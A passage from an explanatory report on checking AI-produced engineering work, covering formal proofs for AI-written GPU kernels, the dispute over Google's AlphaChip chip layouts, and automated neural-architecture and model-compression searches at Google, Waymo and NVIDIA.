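This stricter standard also rules out useful optimizations. In a matrix multiplication, the kernel has to add the products in the same order as the reference, so a faster kernel that changes the order would fail even if its rounding errors were smaller. Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels. A team that wants speed would need a proof that the rounding error stays within a set limit, which neither system provides.

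The system uses two separate checks. Lean checks the calculation, but on a translated version of the kernel that runs the threads in sequence and assumes there are no races. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, must prove that the original kernel has no races and stays within its memory. A kernel needs both proofs, since the Lean proof may not apply to a kernel with races. The team also accepts the results of an automatic solver without having Lean check them.

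On 30 KernelBench problems, Claude Opus 5 passed the Lean check on all 30, the VerCors check on 23, and both on 22. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the Lean check on 18, the VerCors check on 23, and both on 11. The team chose problems that its translator supported and ran each model through the set only once, so the results are a poor guide to other kernels. Some kernels that failed the VerCors check were safe. One passed on the next attempt after Opus 5 stated the array sizes, with no change to the code.

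### Costs and unsupported operations

For the single-operation kernels on NVIDIA GPUs, LARK's proofs with GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per certified kernel, including failed attempts. This could be a small expense for one widely used kernel, but certifying 1,000 candidates in a search would cost about $73,000. LARK is therefore better suited to checking the winning candidate than to evaluating candidates during the search. Less ambitious proofs can be much quicker. *ProofWright* reports about three minutes per kernel for a system that proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the kernels written for KernelBench's simplest tasks. The system could prove that a kernel matched its reference only for a class of kernels that calculate each output element separately.

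LARK also doesn't support many features that fast kernels use, including BF16, 8-bit numbers, background data copies, and atomic operations, which let threads safely update the same memory location. Adding support takes work. For example, bringing the system from PTX to CUDA took up to 39 person-days.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) shows that proofs can cover some of these operations. Its machine model includes background copies and atomic operations, but the proofs took 34,034 lines for 454 instructions. Half of those lines were for a single matrix-multiplication kernel with 98 instructions. The kernels were also simple and handwritten, not compiler output.

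Vedadi Gargary and colleagues consider direct proofs for optimized production kernels impractical. They have language models write simpler versions of the new kernel and the reference, test that each gives exactly the same output as its original, and then prove that the simpler versions compute the same function over the real numbers. The method can handle operations that the proof system doesn't support, but it could miss an error on an untested input because the simpler versions are only tested against the originals. It found two wrong kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests, and two clear bugs in much larger kernels that each run an entire model.

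### What a certificate leaves out

A LARK certificate applies only to the array sizes in the task. Its machine model also has unlimited memory, so the proof doesn't rule out a write beyond the memory the surrounding program has allocated. That write could corrupt other data even if the kernel's output were correct.

These proofs also don't cover faults in the compiler or the chip. Koska and colleagues explicitly assume that NVIDIA's compiler and hardware follow the PTX rules. If the compiler translates a proven kernel incorrectly, the GPU will run a program that the proof doesn't apply to, so engineers still need to test the compiled kernel on the chips that will run it.

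A proof of correctness also doesn't show that a kernel is fast. The LARK team timed its certified kernels separately, at one problem size per task. The PTX versions were faster than the best available library on 11 of the 14 tasks for which a library existed. For a batch of matrix multiplications, NVIDIA's library was about 1.3 times as fast as the certified PTX kernel. The library uses newer instructions that LARK doesn't support, so a team that required a LARK certificate would have to accept the slower kernel.

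### Whether anyone requires a proof

None of the sources consulted names an organization that requires a machine-checked proof before putting a kernel into production. Proofs are more established in chip design, where formal equivalence checking is the standard way to verify a rewritten circuit.

Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that startups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use Lean to verify ordinary software. Someone must write a specification before the software can be proved correct. This is easier for AI-written kernels because their developers usually have a PyTorch version that already defines the intended calculation, though not how much rounding error to allow.

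## AlphaChip's floor plans for Google's TPUs

AlphaChip is a Google system that arranges components on a chip, and Google has used its layouts in several generations of its TPUs. Moving a component doesn't change what the circuit is meant to compute, so there is little question of whether the result is correct, which is what proofs for GPU kernels address. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than those people or other software would have produced.

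### Placing macros one at a time

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A typical TPU block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. A netlist records which components are connected. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go, and a poor choice leads to long wires, late signals or more wires in one spot than will fit. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that describes AlphaChip, reports that human designers spend months on this. One reason is that design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single layout.

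AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, as AlphaDev does. It lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and places the macros one by one, largest first. A neural network gives each grid cell a probability, after the system has ruled out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. Once the last macro is in place, a simpler program positions the standard cells in a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together. Only then does AlphaChip receive a reward for the whole layout:

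reward = −wire length − λ · congestion − γ · density

The *Nature* paper sets both λ and γ to 0.01. To estimate the wire needed for a group of connected components, AlphaChip draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width and height. For components at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the basic estimate is 8. The paper's version adds 1 to each side and applies a correction for groups with many components. Congestion is the share of wiring space that estimated routes would use, averaged over the most crowded 10% of grid cells. Density measures how full the grid cells are.

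All three are proxy metrics, used because AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn from and design software takes hours to measure each one. The formula doesn't include timing or power, although Mirhoseini and colleagues expect shorter wires to help with both.

AlphaChip can also practice on other blocks before it starts on a new one, a step called pre-training. For the paper's main results, Google pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it on each new block for up to six hours.

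### Whether a layout can be built

A layout leaves the logic alone, unlike AlphaEvolve's rewrite of a TPU arithmetic circuit, but it can still make a chip too slow or impossible to manufacture. Engineers find this out with the same checks they use on any layout. One flow is public because Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used it to compare AlphaChip with other methods. The team is at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and a journal accepted the current version of the paper in December 2025. After the macros are in place, the main steps are:

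- **Legal positions.** Software shifts the macros slightly so that they don't overlap and sit where the manufacturing process allows.
- **Power grid.** Software adds the metal lines that supply electricity, which take up space that signal wires could have used.
- **Cells and clock.** Software places the standard cells and builds the clock tree, the network that carries the clock signal to every register.
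- **Routing.** Every connection gets an actual path. Mirhoseini and colleagues consider a layout unusable if its congestion is over 1%.
- **Timing.** Software calculates whether each signal arrives before the clock needs it.
- **Power.** Software estimates how much electricity the block will use.
- **Design rules.** Software checks the drawing against the factory's rules, such as the minimum space between wires.

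Engineers report timing as slack, the time a signal has to spare. In one UCSD test, signals had 1.3 nanoseconds to arrive and the slowest took 1.44, so the worst negative slack was −140 picoseconds. Total negative slack is the sum of the shortfalls of all late signals. Engineers can often fix a small shortfall later, but the *Nature* paper estimates that one considerably above 150 picoseconds is too large to fix later.

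Sign-off repeats the timing, power and design-rule checks on the finished chip in more detail. Engineers normally also compare the drawn wires with the netlist to find missing or wrong connections. Because place-and-route software resizes gates and inserts extra ones to strengthen signals, they usually run an equivalence check on the logic too. These checks don't depend on whether a person or software placed the macros.

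Google probably didn't do all of this work itself. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, a critical review of the *Nature* paper, Markov (2024) writes that an unnamed third party handled the power grid, the clock tree and the final timing work. The third party may have been Broadcom, which was Google's only TPU design partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined in late 2025, according to *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If so, people with no stake in AlphaChip's reputation carried out some of the most important checks.

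Passing these checks doesn't show that one method is better than another, because nearly every finished layout in the UCSD tests met the design rules, whichever method had placed the macros. The exceptions were all layouts of one design, on which every method left some spacing violations with the same cause in the test setup.

### How Google compared AlphaChip with people and commercial tools

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip's layouts with the TPU team's on five blocks that weren't in AlphaChip's pre-training data. Each cell gives the human result first and AlphaChip's second. Lower is better throughout, including for negative slack, which the paper lists as a positive number.

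| Block | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Wire length (m) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 51.12 / 51.29 | 3.74 / 3.59 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 62.92 / 59.11 | 3.56 / 3.13 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 20.74 / 20.80 | 1.42 / 1.38 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 29.16 / 28.50 | 2.17 / 2.21 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 37.99 / 36.59 | 3.23 / 3.28 |

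AlphaChip had a smaller worst-case delay than the human designs on all five blocks, but a larger total for late signals on three. It used less wire on three blocks and less power on three. The abstract calls its results "superior or comparable" on "all key metrics", which is a fair summary except for the late-signal totals. The largest gain was on block 2, where AlphaChip cut power by 12%. These figures were taken before detailed routing, so the final chip may differ. The TPU team supplied the human results and may have used a slightly different version of the software.

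Google ran a larger comparison in May 2020 but did not describe it until 2024, in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to critics. According to the paper, the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality measurements. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had produced which layout. AlphaChip's layouts ranked first most often, followed by layouts made by people and then those from commercial software. AlphaChip won 13 times, lost 4 and tied 3 against one commercial tool, and won 15, lost 1 and tied 4 against the other.

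This study is the best evidence for AlphaChip because it used real TPU blocks, compared layouts on final measurements and hid their origin. An engineer might still have recognized a familiar layout from its numbers. Google hasn't published the measurements, the names of the commercial tools or AlphaChip's results against people alone. Goldie and colleagues say they didn't publish a comparison with the commercial tools because the license terms forbid it. The study also left out simulated annealing, the method that later posed the strongest challenge to AlphaChip.

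### Which chips use AlphaChip's layouts

Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the sixth-generation Trillium. Google sent the v5e for manufacture in August 2020. Another seven layouts are in Axion, Google's data-center processor. In September 2024, alongside an addendum to the *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* showed how much AlphaChip reduced wire length on average compared with the TPU team's layouts. The Decoder gives the reduction as 3.2% for the v5e and 6.2% for Trillium.

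The wire-length figures are hard to interpret. If Google used AlphaChip's layout only where it beat the human one, and averaged over those blocks, the result would favor AlphaChip even if people did better on all the others. Google also doesn't report timing or power for the same blocks. The growing number of AlphaChip layouts in use is more persuasive, since it suggests the TPU team was satisfied with the earlier ones. Goldie and colleagues write that earning that team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better.

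Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, but the published counts stop at the sixth. Google also cites MediaTek, which extended AlphaChip for its own chips and reports better power, performance and area but gives no figures.

### The critique from inside Google

The dispute began with another group at Google, which wrote a paper called "Stronger Baselines". It argued that AlphaChip had looked good because Google had compared it with a weak version of simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck, but does so less and less often as the run goes on. (Weak baselines have caused similar arguments about automated searches for neural-network architectures.)

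The group let the annealing program make two more kinds of change to a layout, gave it better starting layouts, and allowed both methods the same computing resources. On 20 TPU blocks and 17 older public designs from IBM, the improved annealing usually found better layouts in less time, according to Markov. One reason may be that AlphaChip centers each macro in a grid cell, which spreads small macros apart. On one IBM design, AlphaChip's layout had 44.1 units of wire, compared with 27.5 for the layout from RePlAce, an academic placement program.

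Google declined to approve the paper for publication. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google employee's sworn statement that an internal committee found the paper's claims "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. The two sides report opposite results from Google's code and blocks, and outsiders can't check either result because the TPU blocks are secret.

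In 2022 Google dismissed a researcher involved in the dispute, and he sued for wrongful termination in California. His filings allege fraud in the AlphaChip research. Goldie and colleagues deny it, and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher had told her he suspected fraud but had no evidence. In late 2024 both sides were still citing statements filed in the case, not a ruling. A ruling on his dismissal wouldn't necessarily establish which program places macros better.

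### The UCSD tests and Google's objections

The UCSD team published its first comparison in 2023, using the code Google had released and rebuilding the missing parts. Annealing, human designers and commercial software all outperformed AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the team had not run the method as the *Nature* paper describes it. The later UCSD study repeats the comparison with changes that address their main objections.

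#### Pre-training

The 2023 study didn't pre-train AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. They report that on Ariane, a public processor design, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. The UCSD team points out that Google, in its own instructions, had described results without pre-training as comparable to the paper's or better. Google also didn't release a pre-trained model until August 2024.

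Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used that model in the new study. Pre-training clearly helped on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn without it. On the ordinary version, with 133 macros, pre-training saved little time. The team also tried pre-training its own models, but these did worse than Google's, and some runs on larger or more varied designs failed entirely.

This answers the complaint that nobody had tested a pre-trained AlphaChip. But Google pre-trains on earlier TPU blocks before laying out new ones, and old and new TPU blocks are probably more alike than a TPU and a public processor. Markov suggests that Google may benefit most when it revises a design it has already trained on. Outsiders can't test that without Google's TPU blocks.

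#### Computing resources and training time

The 2023 study used 26 parallel processes to collect training data and eight GPUs, while Google used 512 processes and 16 GPUs. The new study used 256 processes and eight GPUs. Its team argues that more processes only make training faster, and cites Google's follow-up paper, which recommends the eight-GPU setup. The team also doubled the training rounds from 200 to 400 because Goldie and colleagues had objected that the earlier runs stopped too soon.

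A test on Google's own Ariane file supports the UCSD setup. The UCSD team's run without pre-training reached a proxy cost of 0.772, compared with 0.787 for Google's published run (lower is better). A badly underpowered setup should have done worse than Google's.

#### Test designs

Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 designs used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing processes, while Google works at 7 nanometers and below. Smaller processes often print a layer in several passes, which can cause wiring problems at lower densities. The new study adds Google's 7-nanometer Ariane, two enlarged copies of it, and three public designs in an academic 7-nanometer process.

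The team goes a little too far in considering each objection fully answered. The academic process isn't one a real factory uses, Google's Ariane file lacks the information needed to measure timing, and the tests still include no TPU blocks. The main comparison also uses the original method for placing standard cells, because the team wanted to test the *Nature* paper's claims. Google now recommends a better method, DREAMPlace, so its current version might do better than the one tested.

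### What the UCSD tests found

The table shows MemPoolGroup, the largest of the three public designs, in the academic 7-nanometer process. The AlphaChip row uses Google's pre-trained model.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Total negative slack (ns) | Power (mW) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.063 | 27.2 | −629 | 1,402 | 112.9 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | −941 | 1,402 | 10.2 |
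| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | −820 | 1,387 | 0.6 |
| Commercial tool | 1.541 | 23.3 | −225 | 1,343 | 1.1 |
| Human expert | 1.614 | 24.6 | −193 | 1,354 | under 12 |

AlphaChip's layout has the best proxy cost and the human expert's has the worst, but the human layout needs about 10% less wire, uses less power and has less than a third of AlphaChip's total negative slack. The commercial tool's layout is also better than AlphaChip's on all three of these final measurements.

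Across three designs, each tested in three manufacturing processes, annealing beat AlphaChip on wire length in seven of nine cases and on proxy cost in six. AlphaChip won on proxy cost for MemPoolGroup in all three processes, so annealing's lead may not hold on large designs. AlphaChip also beat annealing on total negative slack in five cases according to the paper's table, or six according to its text. The evidence that annealing makes better chips is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The evidence that human experts do is stronger, because their layouts for the two larger designs beat AlphaChip's on every final measurement in five of six cases.

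At the cloud prices the team quotes, AlphaChip's run in the table would cost about $3,700 and annealing's about $33. AlphaChip would finish sooner on hardware like Google's, and a few thousand dollars is trivial for a TPU if the layout is better. But the *Nature* paper's title describes the method as one for "fast chip design", and the commercial tool needed about an hour.

### Why the proxy metric matters

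Most of the dispute is about whether AlphaChip or annealing gets a better proxy score, but a chip's users benefit only from its speed and power. To test how well proxy scores agree with final measurements, the UCSD team took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with good proxy scores and ranked them by proxy cost and by each final measurement. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. In a random pair of these layouts, the one with the better proxy score would have shorter wires about 70% of the time, but better total timing only about 55% of the time.

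The 2023 study reported a similar result, and Goldie and colleagues replied that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning. They also objected that the study excluded layouts with high proxy costs. That objection was fair, because correlations tend to look weaker over a narrow range. But a search has to choose among good layouts at the end, so a proxy that can't rank those is of limited use for timing.

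Timing also varies a lot between runs. In nine runs on the 7-nanometer Ariane, AlphaChip's proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. Three runs with the same settings and random seed gave −164, −228 and −355 nanoseconds. The *Nature* paper reports one timing result per method for each block, so some of the differences in its table may be due to chance, whichever method they favor. Google could run AlphaChip several times and keep the layout with the best real timing, but the same would work for annealing.

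### Missing data and other baselines

Google says it has fully released AlphaChip's code and that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* paper's results before the release. Two components, the proxy-cost calculation and the original program for placing standard cells, are available only as executables without source code. Google hasn't released the TPU blocks or the pre-training data, and Markov notes that Google's annealing code is missing too. As of November 2025, the UCSD team knew of no published independent reproduction of the paper's claims.

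Both sides complained about missing data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the UCSD team more than ten times for the processed netlists behind its 2023 results and never received them. The UCSD team reports that all data and scripts for its new study are public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results. The results for the 12-nanometer process remain partly hidden to protect the factory's information.

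RePlAce was another disputed baseline. In the *Nature* paper, Google considered its layouts unusable for three of five blocks. Markov objects that Google gave it clustered netlists, which it wasn't designed for. Goldie and colleagues say they had consulted Andrew Kahng, one of RePlAce's creators and a member of the UCSD team, about its settings. In the new UCSD tests, a later version of RePlAce needed less wire than AlphaChip in six of nine cases and took less than an hour each time.

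Critics also objected that Google had grouped standard cells using an initial layout from commercial software without saying so in the paper. In 2023 the UCSD team found that this step improved some results by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues then showed that AlphaChip did about as well without it on one TPU block, and the new UCSD study also found no benefit from it.

### Markov's review and *Nature*'s investigation

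Markov's 2024 article combines the internal Google paper and the UCSD study, and concludes that AlphaChip didn't improve on existing methods. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), an earlier version, adds that no reinforcement-learning method reached the top five in an open placement contest in 2023. His argument about baselines is strong, but his suggestion that AlphaChip may have trained on its test designs is speculation. Goldie and colleagues object that he gives no evidence for his charge of cherry-picking, and that he didn't disclose co-writing the internal paper or working for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Other participants also have interests in the dispute, since Kahng helped create RePlAce, and Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design startup.

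In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question, and sent the paper for a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 letter in which the editor concluded that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal removed the note in September 2024 and published the addendum. According to Markov, the researcher who wrote *Nature*'s commentary introducing the paper retracted that commentary.

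The investigation did not lead to a retraction, which counts against the claims of misconduct. It doesn't settle how well AlphaChip performs, because the reviewers finished before the new UCSD study existed. Markov told Communications of the ACM that some of the paper's problems remained after the addendum.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The new UCSD study went through two rounds of review, which addresses Google's complaint that the 2023 paper had none. Google doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply. Other researchers still treat matching human experts as a goal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from expert layouts instead of using a fixed formula, partly because good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical behavior.

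Google's claim of "superhuman" layouts persists outside the research literature. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* (2026) repeats it and attributes it to the company. Goldie and Mirhoseini's startup, Ricursive Intelligence, has raised $335 million, partly because of AlphaChip's results, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* (2026). The startup also plans to automate later stages of chip design, including sign-off.

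### What use in TPUs proves

Google manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts and runs them in its data centers. The layouts must have passed sign-off before manufacturing, and a serious flaw would have been expensive, so their use is more convincing evidence that they were good enough for production than any public benchmark could be.

Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs shows that they passed its checks, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaChip was the best choice. A layout made by a human or by simulated annealing might have passed the same checks and run faster. Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, as companies often do to try out their own tools. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since an efficient TPU is worth far more to Google than a research paper. They are probably right that the TPU team wouldn't knowingly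 accept worse layouts, but the team could choose only among the layouts it had. If nobody produced a well-annealed layout for a block, choosing AlphaChip's over the human one was sensible but doesn't show that AlphaChip was better than annealing.

AlphaChip may also have been useful without producing the best layout. A team with a deadline might prefer a good layout in hours to a slightly better one in months, although a commercial tool that takes an hour would have the same advantage.

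The UCSD results don't prove that Google made a mistake either. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks after training on many other blocks, as the 2020 blind study suggests. Google could test this by running strong annealing and a current academic placer several times each on the same blocks, then comparing timing and power after routing. It could keep the blocks private by publishing the results as ratios, as the UCSD team did for some of its 12-nanometer measurements.

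## Neural architectures and an optimizer found by automated search

Engineers decide whether to adopt a new neural-network architecture using statistics, such as how often the network is right on a sample of test cases. They can check a chip layout against the factory's design rules and compare its wires with the netlist, but a new network has no such standard because its outputs are supposed to differ from the old network's. They can still test that the network runs as intended, for example that a phone computes about the same outputs as the server that trained it. Engineers also use statistics to judge a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, because it is meant to produce different weights.

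Google and Waymo report that they use neural architectures found by automated search in products that run on phones and in cars, and NVIDIA has released language models whose architectures were found the same way. Google also reports training a model for its search ads with Lion, an optimizer found by automated search.

### How architecture search works

*MnasNet* (2018) describes a search at Google for networks that classify images on a phone. It followed the usual steps:

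1. Engineers define the search space, the set of networks that the search may build. MnasNet's networks consist of a few blocks, and for each block the search chooses the type of operation, the number of layers and several other features. A typical space of this kind contains about 10¹³ networks.
2. The search trains each candidate cheaply. Full training takes days, so each candidate made only five passes through the training images.
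3. The search ranks the candidates. It measured accuracy on 50,000 images kept out of training and running time on Pixel 1 phones, then used the results to propose better candidates. It tried about 8,000.
4. The team fully trains the best candidates, in this case 15.
5. The team tests the trained networks on images that played no part in the search or the training.

The score in step 3 combined accuracy with latency per image:

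score = accuracy × (latency / target latency)^(−0.07)

The exponent reflects the team's observation that doubling the latency usually improves accuracy by about 5%. A network with 75% accuracy at the target latency scores 0.75, and one that takes twice as long needs about 78.7% accuracy to match it.

The team timed candidates on real phones because the number of arithmetic operations is a poor predictor of speed. Two older networks, MobileNetV1 and NASNet-A, need about the same number of multiplications and additions per image, but MobileNetV1 took 113 milliseconds and NASNet-A took 183.

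Accuracy after five passes is also a proxy metric, and it may favor networks that learn quickly at first over those that end up most accurate. Some searches reduce computation further by training one large network and scoring candidates as parts of it. The abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Hyperscale HW Optimized Neural Architecture Search (Google)* claims that such a method can cover up to 10²⁸⁰ networks and handle large volumes of production traffic. A candidate scored with shared weights may still perform differently when fully trained on its own.

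### Why the best of 1,000 scores is too high

Accuracy scores, like timings, are noisy, because training starts from random weights and the test images are only a sample. If 1,000 networks all have a true accuracy of 75% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best score will on average be about 76.6%, which is 3.24 standard deviations too high.

The problem remains when some networks really are better. Suppose the true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the winner's score is about 2.3 points above the average. Half of the variance in scores is due to luck, so the winner's true advantage is about 1.15 points. Trying more candidates would increase both the true advantage and the overestimate.

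The remedy is to train the winner again and test it on new images. Retraining alone isn't enough, because a network that suited the first set of test images by luck may suit them again. Testing several finalists and reporting the best also brings back some of the bias. With 50,000 test images and 75% accuracy, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.19 points, so the best of 15 equally good finalists would score about 0.3 points too high, plus some more from training noise. MnasNet's reported advantage over MobileNetV2, an earlier human-designed network, was 3.2 points, far too large for this effect to explain.

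### Vision networks on phones

Google used MnasNet as the starting point for MobileNetV3. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) compares both networks with MobileNetV2 on three phones. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet test images that a network labels correctly, and times are in milliseconds per image.

| Network | Accuracy | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 64 | 76 | 56 |
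| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 71 | 86 | 61 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 75.2% | 51 | 61 | 44 |

MobileNetV3-Large is 3.2 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 and takes about 20% less time on all three phones. The speed comparison is fair because the team timed every network again. MobileNetV2 took 75 milliseconds on a Pixel 1 in the earlier MnasNet paper but 64 in the new tests, so reusing the old figure would have exaggerated MobileNetV3's speed advantage.

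To get from MnasNet to MobileNetV3, the team used a second search method called NetAdapt. It repeatedly generates smaller versions of the network, each cutting the running time by at least 1% of the original. It trains each version briefly and keeps the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and running time. Once the network is fast enough, the team trains it again from scratch. This retraining matters because accuracy after brief training predicts final accuracy poorly. The team found that 10,000 steps of brief training improved the candidates' accuracy during the search but did not change the accuracy of the final network.

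Engineers made some of the largest improvements in MobileNetV3-Large by hand. They redesigned the last layers, which saved 7 milliseconds, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved another 2. Neither change was in the search space. Together, the two changes account for nearly half of the 20-millisecond difference between MnasNet-A1 and MobileNetV3-Large on the Pixel 1.

In the team's tests, the speed gain over MobileNetV2 carried over to other tasks. MobileNetV3 located objects in photos over 25% faster at roughly the same accuracy, and a version that labels every pixel of a street scene was 34% faster at similar accuracy. The tests do not show how well the network performs on dark or blurred photos.

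A speed gain may not carry over to another chip. *MoGA* (2019) timed 100 random networks on a phone's main processor and on its graphics processor and found no obvious linear relation between the two sets of times. *Introducing the Next Generation of On-Device Vision Models* (Howard and Gupta, 2019) describes a relative of MobileNetV3 that Google's search tuned for the Pixel 4's AI accelerator. It located objects more accurately than MobileNetV2 and in slightly less time on that accelerator, but did worse than MobileNetV3 on the phone's main processor.

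The evidence that phones use MobileNetV3 is limited. In workshop slides, Zoph, a Google researcher, says that it "was used in Android phones" but doesn't name a phone or feature. Howard and Gupta's announcement covers the release of the code and trained networks, but not their use in a product.

*Improved On-Device ML on Pixel 6, with Neural Architecture Search* (Gupta and White, 2021) reports that the Pixel 6 camera uses a face detector found by search. The detector matched the accuracy of a heavily optimized earlier model while using about 70% of the energy. It helps the camera set focus and exposure, and it is part of Real Tone, a set of features meant to portray all skin tones well. Accuracy across skin tones is therefore an obvious thing to check, but Gupta and White publish no results by skin tone, age or lighting.

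### Waymo's perception networks

Waymo, a self-driving-car company with the same parent as Google, used architecture search to design networks that interpret data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. One network labels each point in a lidar scan as part of an object such as a car, a pedestrian or a tree. According to Waymo's *AutoML* (2019), researchers started with building blocks that Google had found by searching on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. An automatic search then tried hundreds of combinations of these blocks on the lidar task. The method also worked on two traffic-lane detection tasks, and Waymo deployed three of the resulting networks on its cars.

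The team then searched for new architectures from scratch. Training one candidate on the full lidar task takes several days, so the researchers designed a smaller task that takes hours. They tried several versions before finding one on which an architecture's quality correlated well with its quality on the full task. Waymo doesn't publish the correlation, but checking it was sensible, since AlphaChip's proxy score predicted timing poorly.

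The second search covered more than 10,000 architectures in two weeks. Some of the best networks had 20% to 30% lower latency than those from the earlier search at the same quality. Others had an 8% to 10% lower error rate at the same latency. The post says these networks "will be deployed", so they were not yet on the road. It gives no figures for the three networks already on Waymo's cars.

A network can become more dangerous while its overall error rate falls. Suppose 1% of lidar points belong to pedestrians and the old network mislabels 5% of points of every kind. If the new network mislabels 10% of pedestrian points but only 4.4% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 4.5%, roughly 10% lower than the old network's, even though it mislabels twice as many pedestrian points.

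Waymo doesn't publish results by object type, distance or weather, and it doesn't describe any road tests of the new networks. It probably ran such tests, since it calls its system safety-critical. It reports that most networks on its cars return a result in less than 10 milliseconds. But a typical latency doesn't rule out an occasional late result, which could matter when a car has to brake.

### NVIDIA's Puzzle

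NVIDIA's Puzzle starts with a trained language model, called the parent, and searches for a cheaper version of it. The parent serves as a loose reference, since the new model should behave like it but doesn't have to give identical outputs. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, describe how they used it to turn Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into Nemotron-51B:

1. The parent has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Puzzle can keep a part, shrink it, replace it with a simpler one or remove it. With six options for attention and nine for the other part, each layer has 54 possible versions, and the whole model has 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸.
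2. Puzzle trains each replacement part separately to imitate the original. This takes at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 training jobs, compared with 4,320 if it trained every combination.
3. It puts one replacement at a time into the parent and measures how much the model's predictions of the next word change. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. A solver chooses one version of each layer to minimize the total change, within limits on memory and speed. It uses running times measured on the target GPU.
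5. The assembled model trains as a whole on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to imitate the parent.

Step 4 assumes that the effects of separate replacements add up, which can be wrong. If two layers do similar work, removing either one may change little, while removing both causes serious damage. The training in step 5 repairs some of these errors. It raised Nemotron-51B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.4 to 80.2, compared with the parent's 81.7.

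Bercovich and colleagues also tested a search that used a narrower score. They split MMLU's 57 subjects into two halves and chose layers for a smaller model by their accuracy on one half. On the other half, the resulting model scored 66.2, compared with 64.9 for the model chosen by KL divergence. But on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.57, compared with 8.06 for the KL divergence model. The held-out subjects confirmed the gain in general knowledge, but detecting the loss in conversational ability required a different kind of test.

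#### Quality and speed

The team compared Nemotron-51B with its parent on 11 benchmarks. The table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | Parent | Nemotron-51B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.66 | 80.20 | 98.2% |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 92.04 | 91.43 | 99.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 75.85 | 73.84 | 97.4% |
| Summarization (XLSum) | 33.86 | 31.61 | 93.4% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 8.93 | 8.99 | 100.7% |

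On average, the new model kept 98.4% of the parent's scores, but it lost 6.6% on summarization. In a blind test, people who compared the two models' answers rated them about equally. None of the 11 benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The team measured speed on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs under six workloads with different input and output lengths. Each GPU produced 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second as it did with the parent model. The abstract gives only the highest figure.

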